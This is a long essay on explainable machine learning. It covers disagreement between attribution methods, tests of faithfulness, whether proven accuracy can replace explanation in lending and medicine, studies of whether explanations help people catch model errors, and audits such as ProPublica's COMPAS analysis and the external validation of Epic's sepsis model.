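For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One had seen a loan refusal where, according to one method, a bankruptcy made refusal more likely and, according to another, less likely.

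The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods. Their data included records of 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, the risk tool from the Loomis case, and of 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which had seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger on the German data, which had 20 inputs. It was stronger still for a network that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods gave the same positions to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words.

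For photographs, agreement between methods depended on the size of the image pieces they ranked. LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Two gradient methods that ranked single pixels showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, some of them from universities, how they handled disagreements between explanations. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements in their work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample was small, but the same people's choices in a test suggest that a method's reputation matters. When explanations of a COMPAS prediction conflicted, some preferred SHAP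 or LIME because they considered them the right methods for tabular data.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME and the Shapley calculation gave the loan applicant's debt several different values, each correct for a particular neighbourhood or baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces such differences more generally to mathematical choices that the methods' users rarely see. In practice, it is harder to excuse methods that disagree about whether a factor helped or hurt. If one program's output shows that an applicant's bankruptcy hurt her and another's shows that it helped, she will not be reassured to learn that the two used different baselines.

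### Newer tests of faithfulness

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) confirmed the disagreement on credit data. LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important inputs to a credit-risk model but ranked them in different orders. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The paper's system also used a language model to turn attributions into written explanations, but gave it only the top four inputs. Even the top five accounted for only 67.4 per cent of the total attribution, so a fluent explanation could leave out a good deal.

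Several studies have measured how much explanations change when they should not. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's across repeated explanations of the same case. But SHAP responded 3 to 14 times as strongly as LIME to a change in how the data coded numbers, partly because its attributions must add up to the model's output and so change when it does. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) also found LIME less stable than SHAP. On German loan data, LIME's stability score ranged from 0.636 to 0.791 depending on the model. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) judged both methods unstable for a neural network on bank and home-loan data. Instability is a problem for a lender if it means that two identical applicants get different reasons. But stability does not show that an explanation matches the model's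 actual reasons, since a program that blamed every refusal on debt would be perfectly stable.

To test faithfulness directly, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small models whose correct attributions follow from their formulas once the researcher chooses a baseline. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared methods on artificial tables and found that none was best under all conditions. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) tested nine widely used methods on artificial images, tables and time series, and reported significant limitations across the three. It builds on a framework that defines an input's true importance as the change in the output from removing that input. In the loan example, this gives +60 for income and −20 for debt. By that standard, the Shapley values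 of +50 and −30 are slightly wrong, although they are correct by their own definition.

Whether an explanation passes a test of faithfulness depends partly on what the explanation is taken to mean. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality. Shanklin and colleagues examined how measures of faithfulness can conflict. To measure sufficiency, researchers keep only the inputs named in an explanation and check whether the decision stays the same. To measure comprehensiveness, they remove those inputs and check whether the decision changes. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a debt or a recent missed payment, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only her debt scores perfectly on sufficiency, because the debt alone is enough for a refusal. It fails completely on comprehensiveness, because without the debt the lender would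 still refuse her for the missed payment.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that these two measures, and a third based on predicting changes in the score, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that researchers shouldn't expect to find one correct measure, and that the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose. For example, an applicant deciding whether to pay off her debt needs an explanation that scores well on comprehensiveness. They applied this reasoning to the Wells Fargo procedure and found that the rules and aims of refusal notices justified some of its choices but didn't settle others.

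### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

This freedom of choice matters more when the lender has it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as an applicant challenging a bank. In an adversarial setting, the bank prefers an explanation that nobody can use against it. Although explanations can be made to mislead, Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank hardly needs to do this, since it can choose among many defensible explanations.

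Their experiments show that the same decision can be explained in many ways. On the German credit data, there were more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for an ordinary opaque model's decision about each person. When two models reached the same decision about a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even in those cases. In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing a person with everybody instead of with their own group shifted nearly all the importance from one input to the other.

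The result for two models is less damaging than it seems, because different models may reach the same decision for different reasons, and a counterfactual only has to be true of the model the lender uses. But if the lender had several similarly accurate models to choose from, as the pneumonia researchers did, an applicant cannot tell whether the stated reasons reflect something about her or the lender's arbitrary choice of model.

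Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for holding a company to account. They argue that an examiner can check the explanations only if she can run the model on her own cases, and that if she can, she should ignore the explanations and test the model directly for discrimination. This argument is persuasive for a regulator but less so for an applicant, who cannot run the model and may find one true counterfactual more useful than a statistical report. A regulator could narrow the lender's choice of explanations by prescribing a method and a baseline in advance, though the lender would still choose the model.

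### Finding errors with partial explanations

Defenders of these methods reply that an incomplete explanation can still expose a mistake. Bordt and colleagues accept this for cooperative settings, and Ribeiro and colleagues documented a case. They trained a model on a collection of messages that researchers had long shared, to distinguish posts in an internet discussion group about atheism from posts in one about Christianity. The model correctly classified 94 per cent of the messages it had not seen. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were from the atheism group.

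The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject. The model classified only 57.3 per cent of these pages correctly, barely better than guessing. A version trained without many of the misleading words did worse on the original messages, at 88.6 per cent, but better on the web pages, at 69.0 per cent, so the usual test would have favoured the worse model. In another experiment, people without training in machine learning read LIME's explanations and marked words that the model should not use. Each participant spent less than four minutes on average, and after three rounds the retrained models did much better on the web pages.

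Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately built a bad model for telling wolves from huskies, training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME highlighted the snow, 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. The students had studied machine learning and were answering the same questions a second time, so other people might notice less. Still, LIME revealed in a few pictures the same fault that Pomerleau found when his network steered by roadside grass.

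Explanations work well here because the developer can check them. If LIME points to the headers, she can delete them, retrain the model and measure the difference. If LIME is wrong, she has wasted an afternoon. The refused applicant can't check her explanation this way because she has no copy of the model. If the lender wrongly tells her that paying off her debt will get her the loan, she may spend years paying it off before she finds out that it won't.

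## Whether proven performance can replace an explanation

An applicant who cannot check the explanation she receives might be better protected by evidence that the lender's model works. Doctors use treatments that nobody can fully explain because trials have shown that they help, and some philosophers and computer scientists think institutions should judge opaque models by the same standard. The question arises only when no readable model is as accurate as the opaque one, which is more common with images than with data in tables. Insisting on an explanation in those cases could lead to deaths.

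### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared opaque models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century although nobody is sure why it works. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) spells out the implication that if doctors may prescribe such drugs, it seems they may also rely on a generally reliable model, even if they cannot explain how it works.

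London also argued that explanations in medicine are often less trustworthy than test results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. A series of trials disproved this theory. Another plausible theory led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant, which harmed them. Where knowledge of causes is this incomplete, London wanted hospitals to choose models by their tested accuracy. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there was evidence that simplicity helped patients enough to offset the errors.

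He wanted regulators to restrict each model to the tasks on which it had proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, so that hospitals would not rely on its general reputation. Developers would test the model on data from several settings and look for circumstances in which it fails. They would then compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and hospitals would keep measuring those outcomes after adopting it.

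The pneumonia model was right about asthma patients' chance of dying under normal hospital care. London therefore concluded, unlike Caruana, that a model should be tested on the exact decision it will inform. He added that a readable model can lead doctors to mistake its associations for causes. But directly testing the decision to send asthma patients home would have been unethical, and in such cases inspecting the model may be the best protection available.

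Critics have also questioned the comparison with drugs. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) argues that medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools, and that only specialists may operate radiography machines. This is a weak objection, because a radiographer's training does not show that an opaque model needs an explanation. A more important difference is that a model's output can change with the make of scanner or the way clerks code a record, while a tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital. A good trial in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about the next for a model than for a drug. London would call for more testing in more places, which is reasonable but expensive.

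Another objection is that a doctor who does not know the reasons for an AI system's verdict cannot discuss them with the patient. Bjerring and Busch object to "black-box medicine" on this ground, even though they accept that doctors would have a duty to align their verdicts with a system that was more accurate than they were. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* likewise argues that patients want to make decisions that fit their own values, and that calculations nobody can follow cannot serve as reasons. But a patient offered lithium can weigh its known benefits against its side effects without knowing how it works. Good figures on outcomes would let her weigh a model's recommendation in much the same way, if the figures apply to people like her.

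Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, challenge London by his own standard, the health of patients. A diagnosis helps only if the doctor acts on it and the patient accepts it. In an invented example, an opaque model might detect 95 of 100 people with a disease, and a readable model 90. If doctors act on 60 per cent of the opaque model's warnings and 80 per cent of the readable model's, 57 people get treatment with the opaque model and 72 with the readable one. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard conclude that preferring the more accurate black box may itself be a lethal prejudice. Their argument depends on whether doctors make better use of advice that comes with reasons.

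### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had started the deep-learning boom, made the case for performance on Twitter. He asked people to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a human surgeon who cures 80 per cent of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90 per cent but cannot explain how it works. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. In a 2018 article from the University of Toronto, he had argued that people also cannot explain how they recognise a handwritten number.

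Most people would presumably not want a ban. Rudin's proposal would not ban Hinton's surgeon either, since it covers only cases in which an interpretable model performs equally well. But the example assumes that the patient knows the cure rates and that they apply to her. This invented breakdown is consistent with his figures:

| Type of tumour | Share of patients | Cured by human surgeon | Cured by AI surgeon |
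|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Rare | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 90% |

A patient with the rare tumour who relied on the overall rate would cut her chance of a cure from 80 to 45 per cent. The hospital could solve this without explaining anything, by publishing a separate rate for each type of tumour. But it can do so only for groups that somebody has thought to separate and that include enough patients. Suppose the AI surgeon has operated on 30 people with a certain condition and cured them all. If its true failure rate for such patients is p, the chance of a perfect record is

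(1 − p)^30

If a system fails each patient independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in 30 patients is (1 − p)^30. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.095, so a perfect record on 30 patients is compatible with a system that fails almost one patient in ten.

Rudin made a similar point when Quanta Magazine (2023) asked her why it matters what goes on inside a model. She said a doctor needs to know whether the model applies to her patient. If the doctor can see that the model relies heavily on a blood test, and her patient takes a drug that distorts that test, she has a reason to ignore the model's output, one she could not get from an accuracy figure.

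A model can also be as accurate as its maker promises and still give one person the wrong score because of a mistake in the calculation or the record. In the 2021 talk *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin cited Glenn Rodriguez, who was refused parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. Better average performance would not have helped him. To detect such a mistake, someone has to be able to repeat the calculation for the person affected.

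### Whether people are any less opaque

Baldi's remark that scientists rely on brains they do not understand later became a detailed argument about public decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) contend that critics hold machines to a standard that no human official meets. People form an impression of a loan applicant within seconds and may find reasons for it afterwards. Judges rarely have to justify in detail why they believed one witness over another, and appeal courts are reluctant to disturb such findings. People can also give sincere reasons for a decision without identifying what influenced it.

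Zerilli and his co-authors support a right to explanations, but of the kind people give for their own actions. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason is a perfectly good explanation without any account of her neurons. They think explanations of machine decisions should be at the same level, such as how much each factor counted or what would have changed the result. A car insurer, for instance, could tell a driver that she would have qualified for its cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night.

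Zerilli and his colleagues objected to a 2018 report by a British parliamentary committee, which said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of some neural networks. Zerilli and his colleagues feared that the rule would keep out systems that decide better than the officials they would replace.

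Some evidence suggests that people do apply a double standard. In three experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, participants demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the researchers' explanation is that we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide. This casts doubt on the public's reasons for treating machines more strictly, but there may be better reasons.

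The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh offered two arguments. The first is that some failures can be explained only by how a system was designed. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led the aircraft's software to push its nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high would be true but useless. Investigators needed to know that engineers had made the software depend on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that we bear more responsibility for how software works than for how brains work, because engineers can inspect and change software far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain.

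Their second reason is that a network may have no humanly meaningful reasons to report. An image classifier might rely on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of a pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this, so a statement that the network saw four legs would be an approximation at best, and nobody could tell how good an approximation.

The crash shows that investigators need access to a system's design, but a refused loan applicant may not. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, notes that a loan model's developers, the bank's staff, applicants and outside examiners need to know different things. The second argument is more damaging to the proposal by Zerilli and his colleagues, because it relies on the kind of post-hoc explanations that can be unfaithful. They could correctly reply that the reasons people give are often unfaithful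 too, but that is an odd defence of a method meant to make decisions accountable.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that machines can be as transparent as people but argues that they need to be more transparent. He thinks the hidden part of human thinking is stable, much the same from person to person, and relatively safe. He takes his extreme example from writers who fear that an AI system might follow its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would do that, however obscure their motives. His more ordinary worry is that models will discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for.

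Hill probably overstates how alike people are, since two judges can sentence similar defendants very differently. But courts and employers have learned from centuries of experience which human failings to expect, such as favouritism, fatigue and racial prejudice. A machine can fail in less familiar ways, such as steering by the grass at the roadside, which no driving instructor would have thought to check for in a learner. Long experience with one kind of model in one setting could make its failings easier to predict, so the case for a stricter standard is strongest when a system is new.

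Having to give reasons also changes how people decide, but not how a model does. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of reason-giving in law: improving the decision, helping people challenge it, respecting them as agents, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. Reason-giving can improve a judge's decision because a judge who expects to write an opinion takes more care and may discover while writing that her first view does not hold up. When a program explains a model's score afterward, the explanation has no effect on how the model reached that score. The paper concludes that explanations given to the people affected serve only the fourth purpose well, which is worrying if the explanations are unreliable, since they would still strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

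Their conclusion is too sweeping, because counterfactuals can at least show an applicant what to dispute. They also overlook the staff who choose the model. A bank that must give reasons may decide not to buy a system that cannot supply them, as Crawford and Calo observed of financial advisers. The duty to explain then improves decisions before any applicant asks for an explanation.

### Rules that people have to live under

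Vredenburgh's *The right to explanation* gives reasons to think that a lender would owe applicants an explanation even if its model were accurate for every kind of applicant. She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and eventually execute Josef K. without telling him the charge or the rules. He could not have avoided punishment by behaving differently, and he cannot contest the verdict. Her modern example is Washington, D.C., where schools used a complex, proprietary model to decide which teachers to dismiss. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

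Vredenburgh argues that Josef K. lacks "informed self-advocacy", which includes having one's interests taken into account when institutions make rules, and being able to plan around those rules and get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected. She argues that people need these abilities wherever others have power over them in an institution they cannot realistically avoid, including private institutions that control access to credit or work. Her complaint also applies to ordinary bureaucracies, which can be just as opaque as algorithms.

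This interest can support a right only if it is important, widely shared and under threat, if explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, and if nobody could reasonably refuse to accept the burden involved. Decision-makers would then have to explain the rules, including what leads to an outcome and why that is a good basis for it, and people would have free access to experts who could help. Decision-makers would not have to explain the inner workings of the neural network.

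A record of accuracy does little to support any of these abilities. An applicant cannot learn from it whether to pay off a debt before applying again, and it would not have addressed the objection of a job-seeker who thought the commute penalty in Nature's editorial was unfair.

The second test is harder to pass than it looks, because a fresh decision by a loan officer may correct a mistake more reliably than a doubtful explanation would. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and deny that people have a right to most kinds of explanation in most cases. But a fresh decision helps only after a refusal and does not tell people in advance what they have to do to qualify, so the objection does not answer this part of Vredenburgh's argument.

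Her argument applies less well to most diagnoses. Whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on a rule she could challenge, and she mainly needs the scan to give the right answer. But some medical decisions resemble a loan refusal. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers models that predict whether further treatment would be pointless. Families often dispute such decisions because nobody has made clear whether doctors are withdrawing treatment because it cannot work or because the hospital is rationing it. Greater accuracy might make up for the lack of an explanation in the first case, but not in the second, where the family objects to the hospital's policy.

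### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Many demands for explanations assume that a person who sees a model's reasons will be better at noticing when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right in 90 per cent of cases. The share of cases that a person gets right with its help is then

0.9 × a + 0.1 × b

where a is the chance that she decides correctly when the model is right, and b the chance that she does so when it is wrong. If explanations simply make the model more persuasive, a might rise from 0.90 to 0.95 while b falls from 0.50 to 0.30. Her accuracy goes up from 86 to 88.5 per cent, but she is catching fewer of the model's mistakes. Researchers who want to know about oversight therefore have to look separately at the cases the model gets wrong.

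*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight facts about each one. Some saw the weights in the model's formula, and others saw only its estimate. Those who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its good estimates any more closely. Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the large errors the model made on unusual apartments. The researchers thought the extra information had probably overloaded them.

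*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes a test on the kind of decision that courts make. The researchers planned for 300 participants, each judging 50 real cases from either census records or the COMPAS data on rearrest. A third worked alone, a third saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. The model was right about 84 per cent of the time on the census cases and 69 per cent on COMPAS, where guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but the study found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved them further.

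In some experiments the model is so much more accurate than the participants that their best strategy is to copy it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues avoided this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) by using models about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were favourable and to answer law school admission test questions. A person working with a model could do better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

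Most of those participants were not specialists, and specialists might be harder to mislead. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians from 13 American states. The clinicians used written descriptions and chest X-rays to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without a model's help, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The researchers then showed them predictions from an ordinary model and from one with a deliberate bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some predictions came with an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

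| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that difference could have been due to chance. Clinicians given a biased model and an explanation did much worse than those given no model. About two-thirds of the participants had not known that models could be biased in this way. The experiment tested brief exposure to highlighted images, a kind of explanation with known weaknesses, so it does not show that a readable rule would have failed too. It is evidence against a hospital's using such images as its main protection against a faulty model.

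Tirtha Chanda and colleagues obtained a better result in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). They asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas. The doctors were 2.8 percentage points more accurate when the AI system explained its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms than when they used an ordinary AI system. The gain was modest and the set of images small. One likely reason for the better result is that a dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular pigment pattern can check the picture for it, while a person estimating an apartment's price cannot check a weight in a formula this way.

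Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and explanations made no clear difference. This weakens Hatherley's case against London, because an explanation that does not help doctors use a model's advice cannot make up for lower accuracy. It does not affect Vredenburgh's argument, since none of the participants was trying to qualify for a loan or overturn a decision about themselves.

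### What the public prefers

In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), Sabine van der Veer and colleagues asked two citizens' juries in England to weigh the accuracy of AI systems against explanations of their decisions. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. For two medical uses, diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, the jurors preferred accuracy to explanations. For screening job applicants and deciding which offenders to offer a rehabilitation programme, they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more.

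The jurors who favoured accuracy cited the effects of a wrong decision and more efficient services. Those who favoured explanations said that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that bias would be easier to find and correct. Vredenburgh's argument is close to the point about learning and improving prospects, but she was writing about what institutions owe people, while the jurors were saying what they would like.

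Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern in seven studies with 2,475 participants, reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). People wanted AI systems to be interpretable, especially when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy in those same conditions.

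On that pattern, one might expect the jurors to have chosen accuracy for offenders too, since the decision matters a great deal to the offender. The jurors had five days to question experts and discuss the purpose of each system, while survey participants answered alone and quickly, which may account for some of the difference. Because there were only 36 jurors, the juries are better evidence of which reasons people find convincing than of how many people share them. Participants in both projects also had to take the systems' accuracy as given, so they were choosing between a known benefit and an explanation. A real patient or applicant often has only the organisation's word that the model it uses is accurate.

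### Answers that anyone can check

Some outputs are easy to check, so nobody has to take their accuracy on trust. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the answer, whether it came from a mathematician, a neural network or a guess.

A recent case in mathematics works the same way. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials (sums of terms such as 3x²y) to take each point in space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. In 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's AI model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. A mathematician can check such a counterexample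 by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this one was extremely quick to verify, though a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

Nobody needs to understand Fable to accept the result. Like the physicists in Castelvecchi's feature, who wanted more than correct predictions, mathematicians may still want to know why the counterexample works, but they can study the polynomials rather than Fable to find out.

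*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that a doctor may use an opaque model if she can independently confirm what it suggests. It compares her to a writer using a spelling checker, who can see that a word is wrong once the software has marked it. A researcher interviewed by AIhub likewise said that black boxes are all we need when a person can correct or verify the output afterwards. If a model suggests a rare disease that the doctor had not considered, and a blood test can confirm it or rule it out, the reasons for the suggestion hardly matter.

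Most diagnoses are harder to check than that, and often only the positive ones get checked. If a model flags a mammogram, a biopsy can show whether there is a tumour, but if it clears the woman, nobody takes a biopsy, and a cancer it missed may not be found until years later. The prediction for Vedaldi's imagined patient is even harder to check, because she does not yet have the disease, and the operation to prevent it would also destroy the evidence of whether the model was right.

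A loan refusal has the same problem, which affects the lender's claim to proven performance as well as the individual case. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 600 and is repaid by 570 of those borrowers. It can truthfully report that 95 per cent of its approvals were sound, but it has no repayment record for the 400 people it refused. If 300 of them would have repaid, the model was right about only 670 of the 1,000 applicants, or 67 per cent, and the lender would still report 95 per cent. The lender could estimate how many such mistakes the model makes by lending to a random sample of the people it rejects. That would cost the lender money, and most of the people it had already refused would never learn whether the model was wrong about them.

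## Audits, records and disclosure that leave the model closed

A lender's own accuracy figures are more convincing if an outsider has checked them. In *Algorithm and blues*, the Nature editors hoped that researchers would find ways to audit algorithms for bias without revealing them. Outsiders have since found serious faults in models that stayed secret, but what they could find depended on how much they could see.

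### What an outsider can learn at each level of access

An auditor with the least access can only send records to a model and read the results. If she submits two loan applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex and gets different scores, she knows that the model responds to sex. In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2016), the journalism researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos proposed a law that would require American government agencies to run test records submitted by the public through their software and return the results. He also wanted companies to publish error rates, much as carmakers publish crash-test results without revealing how they engineered the car.

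This kind of paired test doesn't show why the scores differ. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment in which changing a web user's gender changed whether the user saw advertisements for high-paying jobs. The experimenters could not identify the mechanism or tell whether the effect would appear outside their data. Equal scores are also weak evidence of fairness, because a model that never receives the applicant's sex will pass the test even if it penalises something more common among women, such as a career break.

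To check whether the scores are right, the auditor also needs outcomes, such as who repaid. She can then count how often people with a given score repaid in each group, still without seeing the model. But nobody, including the lender, knows whether the people it refused would have repaid.

With full access, an auditor can examine the training data and find out exactly what the developers trained the model to predict. That lets her look for the cause of a fault and test a repair.

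### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

The best-known audit based on outputs and outcomes is *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica. They used a public-records request to get the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and searched court and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years. They never saw the formula. Counting a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest, they got these results:

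| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

COMPAS had wrongly flagged 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who were not rearrested (45 per cent), compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who were not rearrested (23 per cent). The opposite mistake, a low score for someone who was rearrested, was more common for white defendants, at 48 per cent compared with 28 per cent for black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

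Northpointe, the developer, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity* (2016), by William Dieterich and colleagues, that a score is fair if it means the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Among the defendants whom COMPAS flagged, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were rearrested. Both sides calculated their percentages from the same eight numbers. ProPublica calculated how many of the people who were not rearrested had been flagged, while Northpointe calculated how many of the flagged people were rearrested.

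Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why a tool generally cannot satisfy both. Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested (its base rate), m the share of those people whom the tool misses, and v the share of flagged people who are rearrested. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags pN(1 − m). Each correct flag comes with (1 − v)/v false ones. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p)N people who are not rearrested gives the false-positive rate:

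false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If a tool has v = 0.6 and m = 0.4 for both groups, the last two factors multiply to 0.4 for each. But in ProPublica's data the base rate, p, was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones, so the false-positive rates are 42 and 26 per cent. Such a tool can have equal false-positive rates only if the base rates are equal or it makes no false positives at all. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

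Publishing the formula would not have settled this argument. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about ProPublica's measure, which gives his chance of being wrongly flagged, while a judge reading a score has reason to care about Northpointe's. A county could equalize the false-positive rates by setting a higher threshold for black defendants, but the same score would then have different consequences for people of different races. Cobbe and colleagues cite the dispute as a reason for developers to record which definition of fairness they chose, so that others can challenge the choice.

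Both measures also rely on arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the apparent difference in base rates comes from policing, and no calculation on these records can show how much.

ProPublica published its data, which allowed others to check its analysis. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein found that the reporters had wrongly kept some rearrested people for whom two years had not yet passed since they were scored. Correcting this reduced the overall rearrest rate from 45 to 36 per cent. It hardly affected the false-positive rates, which depend only on people who were not rearrested.

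### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although Epic had published little about how it worked or how well it performed.

A hospital that runs the model already has its scores and knows which patients developed sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues compared scores with outcomes for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. An alert at a score of 6 or more would have flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those, or 12 per cent, involved sepsis. It would have missed the other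 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, and these are the patients an alert is most likely to help.

Epic's own documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. Much of the gap may come from timing, because the AUC rose to 0.80 when they also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began. By then doctors may already have ordered tests and antibiotics, and a model that uses the patient's record can give a higher score because of those orders. A high AUC obtained this way would be accurate but of little use, since the alert would arrive after the doctors had noticed.

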